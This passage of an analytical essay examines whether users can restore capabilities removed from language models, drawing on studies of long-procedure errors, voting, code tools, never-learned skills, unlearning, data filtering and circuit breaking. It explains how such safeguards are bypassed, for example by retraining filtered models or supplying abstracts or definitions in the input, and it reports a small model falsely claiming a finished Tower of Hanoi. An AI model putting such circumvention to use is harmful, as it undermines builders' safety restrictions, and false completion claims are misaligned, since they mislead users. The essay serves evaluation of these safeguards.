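The number of tokens also depends on how the model records its moves. If it copied out the whole list so far after every move, a solution for eight disks would take 326,400 tokens instead of 2,550.

An outside memory removes most of this difficulty when each step depends on only a little information. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate call to the model for every move of a twenty-disk puzzle. Each call contained only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so it didn't need a large context window. Software carried the new position over to the next call. But the model has to read the strategy again on every call, so a strategy of 500 tokens, read a million times, comes to 500 million tokens.

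The method suits the Tower of Hanoi because the next move depends almost entirely on the current position. Other procedures need results from much earlier steps. When Panda and colleagues let steps use results from up to seven steps back, average accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower than on procedures that used only the most recent results. A model can also learn to retrieve earlier information. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes recurrent models with a search command that lists every place where a pattern occurs in the text. Without the command, such models carry forward a summary of the text and don't look back over it. After training on smaller examples, the models with the command solved problems on networks of 1,000 linked points.

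### How small errors add up

If e is the per-step error rate, the model gets one step right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, it gets two steps right with probability (1 − e)², and all n steps right with probability

(1 − e)^n.

At an error rate of one mistake per thousand steps, a 1,000-step procedure succeeds about 37% of the time. A 10,000-step procedure succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts.

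The formula also gives the longest procedure that a model can complete with a chosen probability s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − e) steps. For an even chance of success, this is close to 0.69 / e, or about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. The twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, so an even chance of finishing it requires an error rate of about one mistake in 1.5 million moves.

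Sinha and colleagues, who derive the same formula, point out that a small gain on short tests can mean a large gain on long tasks. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step scores only slightly higher on single-step tests, but it can complete procedures ten times as long. If a restriction depends on the model making mistakes in long procedures, one modest upgrade may therefore defeat it.

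A user who can recognise a correct answer doesn't need a high success rate. Someone decoding a message can see whether the result reads as English, so if each attempt has a 37% chance of success, they can keep trying and will need about three attempts on average. A user who can't check the answer is much worse off, because a failed run can look like a successful one. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It then listed another 40 invalid moves, and its output ended with the claim that all the disks were on the target peg.

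The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Lawsen objects to the last assumption when people use such calculations to argue that long tasks are hopeless. In Panda and colleagues' arithmetic test, models rarely corrected an answer after giving it. Counting any later correct answer in the same output raised average accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points. This figure doesn't cover errors that a model fixed before it first answered.

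### Error rates that change during a task

The assumption of a constant error rate also fails. Sinha and colleagues supplied both the dictionary and the words to look up, so the models didn't have to plan or know anything. In one experiment, each turn gave one word, and the model replied with the new running total without writing any working. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If the error rate were constant, that would mean about one mistake every 22 turns, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn.

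To find out why, they rewrote the earlier conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more likely the model was to make another mistake, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but still got worse when some were wrong. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, though this works only because the latest total is all it needs.

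They then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With working, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025. Because models of about the same age differed so widely, a judge should measure the error rate of the particular model in question.

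The results of Panda and colleagues (2026) look worse. They gave the full procedure, but no tools, to open models ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Longer procedures also led to more outputs that skipped steps and more that gave no usable answer.

But those averages are a poor guide to any one model. If every model had the same constant error rate per step, a 63% success rate at 5 steps would imply that only about 1 run in 6,500 succeeds at 95 steps, not the observed 1 in 5. The average combines models and tasks with very different error rates, and most of the successful long runs come from those with low error rates. Some failures were also due more to difficult arithmetic than to trouble following steps. Multiplication produced numbers above 10^190, and an answer counted only if it was correct to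 three decimal places. Averaged across models, accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The test didn't include the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how well they would follow the same procedures.

### When supplying the algorithm doesn't help

The best-known evidence against premise 4, that a user can restore a function by submitting a procedure for it, is a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on four puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks. When the researchers put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy didn't improve and still collapsed at about the same point. The same thing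 happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides.

Lawsen replied that the models were reaching limits on the length of their output, and quoted one that had stopped to avoid making its answer too long. He also showed that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under its rules in a boat that holds three. (He credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing.) He was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues now analyse only the smaller versions. His objection about length is weaker. His own estimate allows 12 or 13 disks within 64,000 tokens, and he acknowledges that the collapse comes well before that. Shojaee and colleagues add in their response that the models made wrong moves rather than merely stopping early. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes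 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. On solvable versions of River Crossing, though, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and up to 200 moves.

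This evidence doesn't quite settle whether supplying a procedure helps, because a model that already knows the algorithm gains nothing from reading it again, and the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues answer that Checker Jumping seems less familiar and gave the same result. But in explaining why they didn't allow tools, they write that solutions to their puzzles are well established and probably appear in the training data. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a model can carry out a long procedure than about whether supplying a missing one helps. Testing the latter requires a skill the model never learned.

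The million-move run by Meyerson and colleagues suggests that how the steps are presented matters a great deal. They used the same puzzle and supplied the strategy, but asked for one move per call. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, made roughly one mistake per thousand moves, and the error rate did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. At that rate, it would complete the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time without error correction. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split up the task, but they largely reused Apple's original prompts, so Gemini probably had to work out the strategy itself. The experiments differ in their models and in other ways, but together they suggest that a supplied strategy can help when the model doesn't have to carry out the whole procedure in one go.

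### Voting on each step

A user can reduce the error rate by asking the model for the same step several times. With three answers, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.000297 + 0.000001, or about 0.03%. A 1,000-step procedure that would almost never have succeeded now succeeds about 74% of the time, at three times the cost.

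The table shows the effect of three votes when the model makes one mistake in a thousand steps. Each letter of the cipher counts as one step, which is assumed to take 10 tokens of working.

| Task | Steps | Tokens of working, without voting | Success without voting | Success with three votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher, 100 letters | 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 99.97% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 99.7% |
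| Tower of Hanoi, 15 disks | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | 91% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 20 disks | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | almost 0 | 4% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a stronger rule for their twenty-disk run. They kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a step with probability

1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))^k).

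With an error rate of 0.1% and a required lead of three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong answer at any step is about one in a billion, so a run of a million steps should succeed 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of finishing the twenty-disk puzzle, a model with a 1% error rate needs a lead of four votes, and one with a 10% error rate needs eight.

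Voting is affordable only if it happens at every step, or nearly every step. If each call covers 1,000 steps and the error rate is 1% per step, a call gets every step right only about once in 23,000 attempts. A vote then rarely includes even one correct answer, let alone several that match, and the expected cost of the whole task rises more than ten thousandfold.

Their run completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each move needed a lead of three votes, so the run took at least three million calls to the model. They also threw away any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from reasoning that had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

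Voting helps much less if errors are correlated. Suppose a model's 1% error rate comes from one step in a hundred that it always gets wrong. All three votes on that step will be wrong, so the error rate after voting is still 1%. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some step and usually gives the same wrong answer, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

A short trial can miss such steps. Meyerson and colleagues first ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. If errors had been independent, the team would have expected at most one or two moves in the full run on which the first two votes were both wrong, but they found many more when they counted long and badly formatted answers. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

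Sinha and colleagues also tested voting. They took several direct answers from Gemma3 12B on each turn, using as many tokens in total as the model would have spent on written working, and used the majority answer. Voting helped a little, but much less than writing out the working did. One likely reason is that a model answering without working tends to repeat the same mistake, so the votes aren't independent.

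Voting also requires someone to divide the task into small steps whose answers software can compare. Meyerson and colleagues took the steps as given, and they acknowledge that ordinary code could solve their puzzle. A user who can divide a task this finely has little need for the model, because they have nearly written a program that could run on a laptop for a tiny fraction of the cost of three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues have begun testing a version in which the model divides up the task, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Until that works more widely, users who rely on the model to fill gaps in a procedure can expect to succeed mainly with shorter ones, unless the model can turn the description into a program.

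### Letting a computer run the steps

If a model can write and run a program, it avoids most of the work of executing the procedure itself. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution to the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens, but the models wrote the program in fewer than 5,000. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for precise figures.

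Code helps because it leaves the model fewer steps to get right. The model has to write perhaps twenty correct lines, and the computer then makes the 32,767 moves that the model would otherwise have to get right itself. Even if the model got one line in a hundred wrong, all twenty would be right about 82% of the time. The user can also test the program on three disks first, where a mistake is easy to see.

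Code also weakens the objection that anyone with the procedure could run it themselves, because the model can write the program from a rough description. The model fills each gap in the description once instead of at every step, and the computer can then run the program as often as needed. If the user can copy the program and run it elsewhere, the model doesn't need a tool for running code, which limits what a builder gains by withholding one.

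Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to know how well the models reason. Someone judging a restriction needs to know what a user can obtain, and results from a model without tools can badly understate what a product with a code tool will do.

Some steps still can't be turned into code. Sinha and colleagues note that reasoning is often too fuzzy to implement as a tool, and that even calling the right tool takes reliable execution. If the task is to translate a letter from an invented language, a program can look up the words and add the endings, but the model may have to choose between two meanings of a word from context. The number of steps in the formula is then the number of such choices. With 40 choices and a 1% error rate on each, the whole letter comes out right about 67% of the time. That figure still overstates the difficulty, because the formula counts any mistake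 as failure, and a letter with one wrong word is usually readable.

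## Testing whether a model can use a procedure it was never trained on

Apple's puzzles were too familiar to show whether a supplied procedure can restore a missing skill. Companies train most models on a large part of the public web, so it is hard to find skills that a model never learned. Researchers have got around this by training models only on old text, choosing languages that hardly appear online, and inventing rules for the tests.

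### Designing the test

Telling a modern model to pretend it lacks a skill isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using models of the past to study people, notes that asking a model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned later.

To test models on an invented skill, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, made up words that take one ending for size and another for number. In one prompt, "-il" means small, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many, so "many big wugs" is "wug-or-nak". They drew new words and endings at random for every prompt, so no model could have memorised the answers.

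A tester can then supply material in stages and see at which stage the model starts to succeed:

| Material in the input | With the invented endings | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the question | The answer leaked into training, or the model guessed |
| Examples | "gib-il-um" for small and one, "zud-or-um" for big and one, and so on | The model can work out the rule |
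| Description | The meaning of each ending, and the fact that size comes first | The model can apply a rule that someone states |
| Full procedure | Write the word, look up and add the size ending, then do the same for number | The model can carry out the steps |
| Altered procedure | The same steps, with the endings for "one" and "many" exchanged | The model is using the supplied text |

The altered procedure matters because a model can give the right answer while ignoring the material it was given. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) compared the answers models gave when they had documents supporting the right answer, documents supporting a wrong answer, or no documents. If a model's answers follow the documents even when the documents are wrong, the model is relying on them.

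The tester also needs a matched model that did learn the skill. Suppose a restricted model scores 2% with no material and 50% with the full procedure. The procedure may only partly make up for the missing training, or the task may be hard for any model of that size. If the matched model scores 82% with the same procedure, then the procedure has closed 48 of the 80 points between 2% and 82%, or 60% of the gap.

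### A model with no text after 1930

The closest test to this design uses talkie, a model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights, and its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. This text predates both the digital computer and Turing's 1936 paper on the universal machine. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

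One experiment tested whether a model with no knowledge of computers could learn to write programs in Python, a modern programming language, from examples in its input. Several pairs of old-text and modern models attempted HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, with randomly chosen Python functions in the input as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. This scoring is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of getting at least one right in 100. But it suits a user who can run each program and see which one works.

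The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. The modern models' scores weren't high either, since the chart of results only goes up to about 25%.

The best of talkie's answers involved a shift cipher. The input included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which is correct. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that mostly copies and occasionally changes a symbol could also produce this answer given 100 attempts. People also wrote about ciphers long before 1931, so the idea of decoding probably wasn't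 new to talkie, even though the Python notation was.

Even a one-character edit could be a serious problem for the model's builder, because a user who already has a procedure that does almost what they want may need only a small change. Removing a function from the model's training data will do little against this user if the procedure for a closely related function is easy to find.

The experiment covers only the examples stage of the table. The models had no Python manual and no step-by-step method for turning a problem into a program, so their poor results don't show how well they would do with either.

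Changing the model's weights seems to work better than giving it examples, though a user typing into a chat box can't do this. A developer trained talkie further on 100,000 records of software repair work, after which it scored 4.48% on a set of 446 real repair tasks, according to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* page. The modern twin scored 5.75% after similar training, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page. The margins of error overlap, so the twin's advantage from reading about computers had nearly disappeared. These are the developer's own figures, and both scores are so low that a real difference could be hard to see.

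### Later text in an old corpus

Some knowledge from after 1930 got into talkie. It could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. Levine and colleagues found that it also had knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They had used software to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that later text can get in when a 1925 book has a new preface in its 1960 edition, a library catalogue has the wrong date, or an editor adds footnotes long after publication.

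In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured the leakage by asking several historical models about 1,744 events. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for almost none of the 1,025 events after it. When the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. The score on earlier events is needed for comparison because a model that can't recall anything will also appear to have no leakage. Their own historical model, TypewriterLM, had a 1913 cutoff but had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a periodical that the archive had dated to the year of its first volume.

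Leakage is unlikely to explain much of talkie's programming result. A preface from 1960 can't contain Python, which didn't exist yet. Any leaked code would have raised talkie's score, so leakage would mainly cast doubt on a good score, and talkie's was poor.

The quality of the old text is a bigger problem for the comparison with the twin. Software transcribed the text from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin learned from web text, which doesn't have these errors, so talkie may be worse at Python partly because it learned less from everything it read. On tests of general knowledge, removing questions that would have made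 no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap between the two models.

### New rules for stronger models

Talkie is also small and weak by current standards. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, scores talkie's chat version at 22.6 on knowledge questions and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 98.2. In April 2026, talkie's makers hoped to release a much larger model that summer, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

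To test stronger models, researchers have had to use new or obscure material instead. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents that experts wrote or adapted. One set describes the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others contain the rules of a new game, the syntax of a new programming language or the manual for an unfamiliar product. The documents contain everything the tasks require. They average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. When the researchers withheld the documents as a check, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks.

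With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Models did worst on tasks that required finding a law in experimental data or working in a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. A large share of the failures came from ignoring something in the documents.

The tasks and documents in CL-bench almost always contained the necessary information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) looked for a basis in them for about 17,500 requirements and found one for 95.5%, mostly in explicit statements. The paper also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use the documents, and none did much better than putting everything into the prompt.

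These scores may understate what the models can do. Each task has about 17 checks on average. If an answer must pass all of them, a model that passes each check 90% of the time will solve only about 17% of the tasks, assuming the checks are independent. A fictional legal ruling that fails one check may still be mostly right. A judge who wants to know whether a restricted model could help someone should look at partial success as well as the percentage of perfect answers.

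In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) report even lower scores with programming languages that few people use. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 80 problems in each of five such languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which act on a tape much like Turing's. In another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The prompt included full documentation for the language, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six test cases.

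The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the unusual languages, the best score from documentation alone was 6.2%. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. When models could run their programs and use the results to correct them up to five times, the best score rose to 11.2%. Without that feedback, they solved only problems from the easiest of four levels. No model could write a shift cipher, which is in the next level, even with the documentation and three examples. Talkie, a far weaker model, managed a cipher function because its input already contained one that differed from the answer by one character.

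Documentation can still be useful, but these languages were deliberately made awkward. The models had to learn the commands and also build everything else from them. Even a person who knew Brainfuck's eight commands perfectly would need a long time to write a cipher in it. Supplied material can help more when a new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

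Developers have released newer models since both tests, so neither set of scores should be taken as the limit of current systems.

### Examples and descriptions

A user who wants to restore a function may have examples of it, a description of it or both, and a builder would benefit from knowing which is more useful. Machine Translation from One Book, a well-known test by Tanzer and colleagues, shows how hard the two are to separate. A model must translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, mainly from a single grammar book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long inputs, the designers prepared one extract of about 50,000 tokens, with an overview, a table of word parts and a full word list, and another of about 100,000 tokens with the most important chapters. They also supplied 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations.

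A model that translates well when given a grammar, a word list and translated sentences might have used the grammar, or it might have used the word list and imitated the sentences. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the test with each of the three alone. The results would help show what a user needs to get around a restriction. If the model relies mostly on the sentences, a user with a few hundred of them might not need a linguist's account of the language. If it relies mostly on the grammar, the user needs a source that explains the rules, which may be harder to find.

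Yang and colleagues designed their test of made-up words so that imitation and rule-following would give different answers. Each prompt gave the meanings of the four endings and three of the four combinations, and the model had to produce the fourth. In the example above, the prompt included "zud-or-um" for "big, one", and the model had to produce the form of "wug" for "big, many". Copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um", while combining the endings gives "wug-or-nak".

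Of the 17 models tested, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three showed no clear preference. The models that copied could produce combinations shown in the prompt but could not reliably build one that was missing. Talkie's correct programs fit the same pattern, since most of what they contained was either very simple or already in the input.

A user can restore a function more easily if the model can combine rules than if it mainly copies examples. They can describe the parts separately and leave the model to put them together, instead of having to find an example very close to the result they want, so they need to know much less about the finished procedure.

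Another kind of test gives the model examples without explanation. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. A string might be a row of digits, such as 1 2 3 6 5. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 valid strings, either in the input or as training data that changed the weights. They checked whether the models gave new valid strings a higher probability than similar strings that broke the rules.

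Training usually worked better than putting the same strings in the input, though a few models did almost as well either way. When the examples were in the input, performance also depended on which symbols the language used, even when its rules were the same. Neither method helped much with languages very different from the one in the examples. So a model may learn a skill less well from a thousand examples in its input than from training on them. But the models were never given a written rule, so the experiment doesn't show that one would work equally poorly.

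### Scale and training

Size alone doesn't predict whether a model can use supplied material. Ghosh and colleagues found that larger models learned better from examples in the input, and talkie's makers saw slow improvement as their models grew. But in Yang and colleagues' test, Pythia-12B, with 12 billion weights, copied the nearest example, while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh of its size, combined the endings correctly. Their developers trained them differently, which seems to have mattered more than the number of weights.

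The amount of training text may be one reason. Yang and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model, through its training. At first, the example closest to the question influenced the model's answers most. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the question itself gained more influence. The model didn't choose the right form more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't write the form without a list of choices until about 3.6 trillion.

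Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, so by this measure its training ended before even the first change. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it offers another explanation for talkie's small edits. A model trained on ten times as much old text might do much better with the same Python examples, even if it still had no knowledge of computers. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of such text.

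Whether a model can use a supplied procedure also depends on what it practised during training. Yang and colleagues found that a small model didn't learn to combine endings from extra text that defined terms and later used them, but did learn from artificial documents containing definitions of endings followed by prompts to produce them. Exercises based on real documents improved its use of newly defined labels but had no effect on the endings. A judge therefore can't assume that a model that follows one type of supplied rule will follow another.

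Training can also make a model depend more on its input. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on exam questions together with eight documents, and varied how many of the documents came from the same subject. Models trained with relevant documents later did better when given helpful ones, but they did worse when given none and were more likely to follow misleading ones. Training an assistant to answer from supplied manuals might therefore make it more likely to follow a procedure supplied by a user, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

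### When the results mislead

If a model already knows some of the procedure without the testers realizing it, the supplied material can seem more effective than it is. Brainfuck, one of the rare programming languages in EsoLang-Bench, still has about 2,000 projects listed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Publishing a test can also make it less useful, because later models may train on the questions. *SIEVE* (2026), which used the Kalamang test to study learning from written text, omits example questions for this reason.

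Withholding the material will show whether a model can already answer the questions, but not whether it has a related skill. No model was trained on the law of a country that Dou and colleagues' experts invented, but all of them were trained on a great deal of real law and have learned how a judge applies a rule to a case. This makes the test a fair measure of what a user could restore when a builder has removed one topic and left the rest of the field. If the builder has removed the whole field, the restricted model will lack that background, and the test will overstate how much a document can restore.

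A weak prompt can understate what a model can do. On Befunge-98, one of the languages in EsoLang-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the problems from documentation alone, 8.8% with three examples added, and 11.2% when it could run its programs and correct them. The style of the question can also matter. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Since a determined user will try many prompts and keep the one that works, the tester should try several and report the best result.

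Results from a small model can also mislead, especially when it fails. If a small model can restore a function from a page of instructions, a stronger model that also follows instructions better probably can too, but the stronger model may also succeed where the small one fails. Talkie's trouble with Python is therefore weak evidence that a leading model would fail to learn a missing skill from its input. To support a claim about a particular restricted model, the tester has to remove the skill from that model or a close copy, then supply the missing material.

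## Removing knowledge from a model, and testing it with the knowledge supplied

Several groups have removed knowledge from a model, supplied it again in the input and measured what changed. Their results differ a good deal, largely because they removed the knowledge in different ways.

Data filtering keeps material out of the training text, so a builder who later finds that the filter missed something may have to retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning removes knowledge from a model that has already been trained. It began as a privacy measure, because people may ask a company to delete their data, and retraining a large model after every request would be far too expensive.

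Unlearning is exact if nobody could tell the result apart, statistically, from a model trained without the material. Most methods for language models only approximate this. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the next word of a text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make it less probable. On its own this can ruin the model's other skills, so many methods also train the model to keep them. They try to make the following quantity as small as possible:

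−a × F + b × R

F is the model's error on the material it should forget, R is its error on the material it should keep, and a and b set the balance between the two.

### What a closed-book test leaves out

Builders usually check either method with a closed-book test, in which they question the model about the removed subject without giving it any reference material. A low score shows only that the model doesn't produce the answers unaided, but many users of a real product will be able to paste in the missing information.

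An open-book test supplies the removed knowledge in the input, before the question. If the model still scores low, it may be unable to use that particular knowledge, or the removal may have left it unable to use any knowledge in its input.

### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain why a user can often restore a deleted concept with very little text. They divide knowledge into basic features, which they call axioms, and concepts built from those features, which they call theorems. Their example has six features and three animals:

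| Concept | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cat | has ears, eyes and a tail |
| Tiger | is a cat, big and striped |
| Zebra | is big, striped and gallops |

Suppose a builder wants a model that can't reason about tigers, and deletes the concept perfectly. The model keeps "big" and "striped", which it needs to reason about zebras, and "cat", which is still allowed. A user who types "a tiger is a big, striped cat" has given the model everything it needs to tell a tiger from a zebra. The builder could prevent this by deleting "striped" as well, but the model would be worse at reasoning about zebras.

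The argument holds even if the deletion is perfect. A model that has never seen the word "tiger" still has all the concepts used to describe one, so it can learn what a tiger is from the same sentence. Shumailov and colleagues therefore define "ununlearning" to cover knowledge a model never learned as well as knowledge that was removed, and they conclude that even exact unlearning can't control what a model will do. They say builders will also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

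The argument is supported by worked examples but no measurements, and it is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. The one-line definition of a tiger lets the model recognise one, but it doesn't include what tigers eat or how many are left in the wild. The user has to supply those facts one by one, like entries in a telephone directory. A shift cipher is more like recognising a tiger, since its rule combines the alphabet with counting.

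Shumailov and colleagues also assume that no removal method can do better than leaving the material out of training. Some of the experiments below cast doubt on this.

### Training a model without part of biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of data filtering. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they filtered out text about certain areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect with a public set of test questions related to those areas but harmless in themselves.

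Their filter has two stages. The first looks for words on a list, and any document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training text. If the subject were ciphers, a cookery book would pass at once, while a page containing both "ciphertext" and "decryption key" would go on to the second stage. In that stage, a small language model, which the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, classifies the page by whether it is really about the subject. Only about 8% of documents reach this slower stage, and the researchers estimate that it used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

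They also tried skipping the second stage and deleting every document the word list caught, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training text. This certainly removed harmless biology too, but scores on general knowledge tests barely changed.

The closed-book test has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. A model could therefore beat chance without knowing the subject. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

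The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back in, as anyone who has downloaded the weights could do. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, generally failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing power. The documents they used belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to create, including its test questions. Retraining a filtered model is therefore still possible, but the attacker needs a large, specialised set of documents as well as a computer.

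The researchers hoped that teaching the models false information about the subject would strengthen the protection further. It made little difference and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough of the style of biology to guess better.

### The same models with the book open

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 scientific papers and had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial after reading it. Each model being tested then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

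With the abstracts in the input, both the filtered models and the models trained on the full dataset did well. A single paragraph was enough for the filtered models to answer any one question, although ten thousand steps of retraining had not given them this knowledge.

The researchers then added a safeguard called circuit breaking to the filtered models. It trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal signals unrelated to the ones it used to produce, while signals for other text stay as they were. With this addition, the models failed to answer biology questions correctly even when the answer was in front of them. The two safeguards have different weaknesses, as the results show:

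| Test | Filtered model | Filtered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Does poorly | Does poorly |
| Open-book | Does well | Does poorly |
| Retraining, then closed-book | Resists | Resists |
| Retraining, then open-book | Does well | Does well |

Circuit breaking depends on the weights staying unchanged. When the researchers used it without filtering, further training quickly undid it, even on ordinary encyclopedia text. It can therefore protect a hosted service, where users can't change the weights, much better than it can protect a model that anyone can download.

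The open-book test is also easy. By design, a non-expert who has the abstract can answer the question without any model, so a correct answer shows only that the model can find a fact in a paragraph. A builder would worry more about whether the model could combine fifty abstracts into a plan, and the Kalamang and CL-bench tests, which use long documents, suggest that this is much harder. A filtered model's success on the open-book test refutes a claim that it "cannot answer questions about the subject", but it is only weak evidence that a user could restore a complicated skill.

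The filter also left most biology in place, so the models still had the background needed to understand the abstracts, such as what a cell or a protein is.

### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed a whole subject, and did so more precisely. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve biology. To filter out cryptography, for example, a filter that works on whole documents would have to either keep or delete an entire biography of Julius Caesar that contains one paragraph about his cipher. Rathi and Radford's filter labels each token separately, so it can remove just that paragraph.

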